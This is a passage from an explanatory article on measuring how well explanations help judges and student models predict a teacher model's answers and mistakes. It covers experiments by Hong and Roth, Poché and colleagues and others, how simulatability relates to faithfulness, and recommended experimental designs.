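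Much of the difference came from about 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. When Tang and Yen left those tokens out of the training loss, the gap between the Granite students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't shrink it. For the Qwen students, the gap fell only from 27.7 to 19.6 points, so the other tokens must also have contributed. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker and the Granite students hardly differed.

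### When another model's reasoning works almost as well

Hong and Roth's June study is a good test of how much a gain in prediction depends on the teacher. Chains of thought helped the judge most. Hong and Roth also had the judge predict one model's answers from another model's reasoning.

Llama's reasoning helped more with its own answers than with the other models' (24.0 points against an average of 18.2), but some models may simply be harder to predict than others. It is fairer to keep the predicted model fixed and change whose reasoning the judge reads. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

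| Model to predict | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning helped the judge most in predicting that model, but the margin was as small as 0.4 points. When predicting Llama, the judge gained almost as much from Qwen's reasoning as from Llama's. Most of the benefit must have come from something the models' reasoning had in common.

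The models had read a passage, but the judge was given only the two questions, the model's first answer and, in one condition, its explanation. Any model's chain of thought could have supplied facts from the passage, so the judge may have become better at answering the second question rather than at understanding the model. But those facts don't explain everything, because for Llama the sentence that most influenced its first answer raised the judge's accuracy by 16.9 points, while a random sentence raised it by 4.5.

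Hong and Roth also used a version of Pruthi and colleagues' test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student to imitate each model, with or without training on its explanations. Here are the gains in percentage points for the judge and for the trained student:

| Explanation | Llama, judge | Llama, trained student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
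| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

The benefit of the influential sentence disappeared in the trained student. One likely reason is that this student saw the passage during the test, so it didn't need a quotation from it. The student also had to apply what it had learned to new passages, while the judge could use the explanation immediately. Chains of thought still helped the trained student, a lot for Llama but only a little for Mistral. A gain with a prompted judge is therefore weak evidence that a student could learn the same thing from training.

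The choice of judge mattered too. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, Llama's chains of thought still gave 17.9 points, but the influential sentence gave only 3.9.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

In Poché and colleagues' experiments, some predictors scored above 0.7 without any explanations, although the classifier they had to predict was wrong on half of the test cases. That score sets a minimum on how many of its mistakes they shared. Let a be the share of the classifier's right answers that the predictor matches, and b the share of its wrong answers that it matches. Then

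score = (a + b) / 2

If the score is 0.7, then a + b = 1.4. Since a can't be more than 1, b must be at least 0.4, so the predictor made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. If it matched only 90% of the right answers, it matched 50% of the wrong ones.

These predictors were given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, so they can't have learned the mistakes from the classifier. Perhaps many models misclassify the same ambiguous texts, and some of the "true" labels may be wrong. Matching a teacher's mistakes is therefore not enough to show that a student has learned how the teacher behaves. The student also has to match more of them with the explanation than without it.

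On IMDB film reviews, the predictors clearly solved the task instead of predicting the classifier's output. With only the task description, they matched the true labels more than 90% of the time, but they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, whichever prompt they were given. Across all the datasets, adding examples or explanations left most predictions unchanged. Explicitly telling the predictors to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they would disagree with it, generally lowered the score.

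The content of the explanations sometimes seemed to make no difference. For a classifier that had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked dentists to "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The predictors' average score was 0.712 with either method.

Poché and colleagues found that hiding the category names favors explanations that reveal them. When the names were hidden, an explanation that only gave each category's name raised the score by 13.8 points and beat the best real explanation method by 2.2 points, but it made almost no difference (0.2 points) when the names were already visible.

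These predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Larger models might be better at setting aside their own answers, but they would also be better at solving the task. Explanations helped most when the predictors had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, perhaps because that task was harder for them to solve alone.

### Whether simulation measures faithfulness

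Some researchers use simulation to judge whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues call their normalised simulatability gain a faithfulness metric, reasoning that more faithful explanations lead to more accurate predictions. In January, Hong and Roth described simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or language model makes the predictions. Poché and colleagues distinguish the two, treating faithfulness as a property of the explanation and simulatability as a measure of its usefulness.

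Simulation gain is better than task gain for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the teacher, because a faithful account of a teacher's mistake can lower task gain. In the loan example, truthfully telling the student that the teacher rejects self-employed applicants lowers the student's accuracy by 8 points. Earlier experiments also showed that false or shuffled rationales can raise a student's accuracy, so an explanation can produce a high task gain even if it has nothing to do with how the teacher works.

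But an explanation can also predict well and be wrong about the cause. Suppose the bank's model rejects anyone who doesn't attach a payslip, and hardly any self-employed applicants have one. "The model rejects self-employed applicants" would then predict nearly all its decisions, although employment status plays no part in them. A researcher could expose the error by asking about a self-employed applicant who has a payslip, or an employee who doesn't. The test will catch the error only if it includes cases like these, and someone has to think of payslips to include them.

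No set of questions can distinguish two processes that always give the same answers. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know whom the model will reject. It matters more if the bank plans to change the model, because two processes that behave alike now might respond differently to further training.

A low simulation gain doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. If the predictor already uses the 40% rule to predict the model's answers, a truthful explanation of that rule won't improve its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues noted that an explanation can also be true but irrelevant to the next question.

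When Mayne and colleagues exchanged explanations between models, an outside model's explanations gave most of the same benefit, even though it can't report on the original model's process. Those explanations could plausibly still be accurate, since different models may reach their answers in these cases in similar ways. If so, the ordinary gain mostly measures whether an explanation describes a common way of reaching the answer. The much smaller advantage of a model's own explanations over an outside model's is better evidence of self-knowledge.

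Simulation gain is therefore better evidence about faithfulness than task gain, but it isn't a measure of faithfulness. This evidence is strongest when the explanation leads to a correct prediction that a well-informed outsider wouldn't have made. Hong and Roth are similarly cautious in their June paper, noting that an explanation can improve prediction and still differ from others in how faithful it is.

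### Separating the two in an experiment

Researchers can start by scoring the student's answers against both the correct answers and the teacher's answers, and reporting the results separately for questions the teacher gets right and wrong. Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the teacher's mistakes than would occur naturally. Suppose a teacher is right 90% of the time, and a predictor matches 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. That predictor agrees with the teacher 89.5% of the time overall. A second predictor that ignores the teacher and always gives the true answer agrees 90% of the time, even though it predicts none of the teacher's mistakes.

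| Predictor | Ordinary questions | Half of the teacher's answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned some of the teacher's mistakes | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Always gives the true answer | 90% | 50% |

On ordinary questions, the predictor that knows nothing about the teacher comes out slightly ahead. With more mistakes in the test, the other one leads by 17.5 points. The balanced score doesn't say how often someone would predict the teacher correctly in normal use, but researchers can calculate that from the separate results:

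ordinary agreement = (1 − error rate) × share of right answers matched + error rate × share of wrong answers matched

This method needs questions with known answers and enough teacher mistakes to study. If the teacher is wrong 2% of the time, finding 500 mistakes takes about 25,000 questions.

To test whether an explanation contains information specific to the teacher, researchers can replace it with one that another model wrote for the same answer. The predictor should have the same background material in every condition, including any passage, because otherwise an explanation can help just by supplying facts. For explanations that quote the passage, a random sentence from it is a useful comparison. Poché and colleagues also advise choosing tasks that the predictors can't easily solve alone.

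For students that learn by training, Stanton and colleagues add a second student, trained the same way on a different teacher. If both students agree equally often with the first teacher, that agreement probably comes from general ability. The comparison works best when the two teachers are equally accurate but make different mistakes. If the first student matches more of the first teacher's mistakes than the second student does, it has learned something specific to that teacher.

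Even this wouldn't show that the explanations were responsible, because a student can acquire a teacher's habits from numbers or correct answers to science questions. Researchers would need to train one group of students on the same teacher's answers without explanations, and another on the answers with the explanations replaced by an equal amount of the teacher's writing about something else. If the students given the real explanations still matched more of the teacher's mistakes on new questions, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to the teacher's style.
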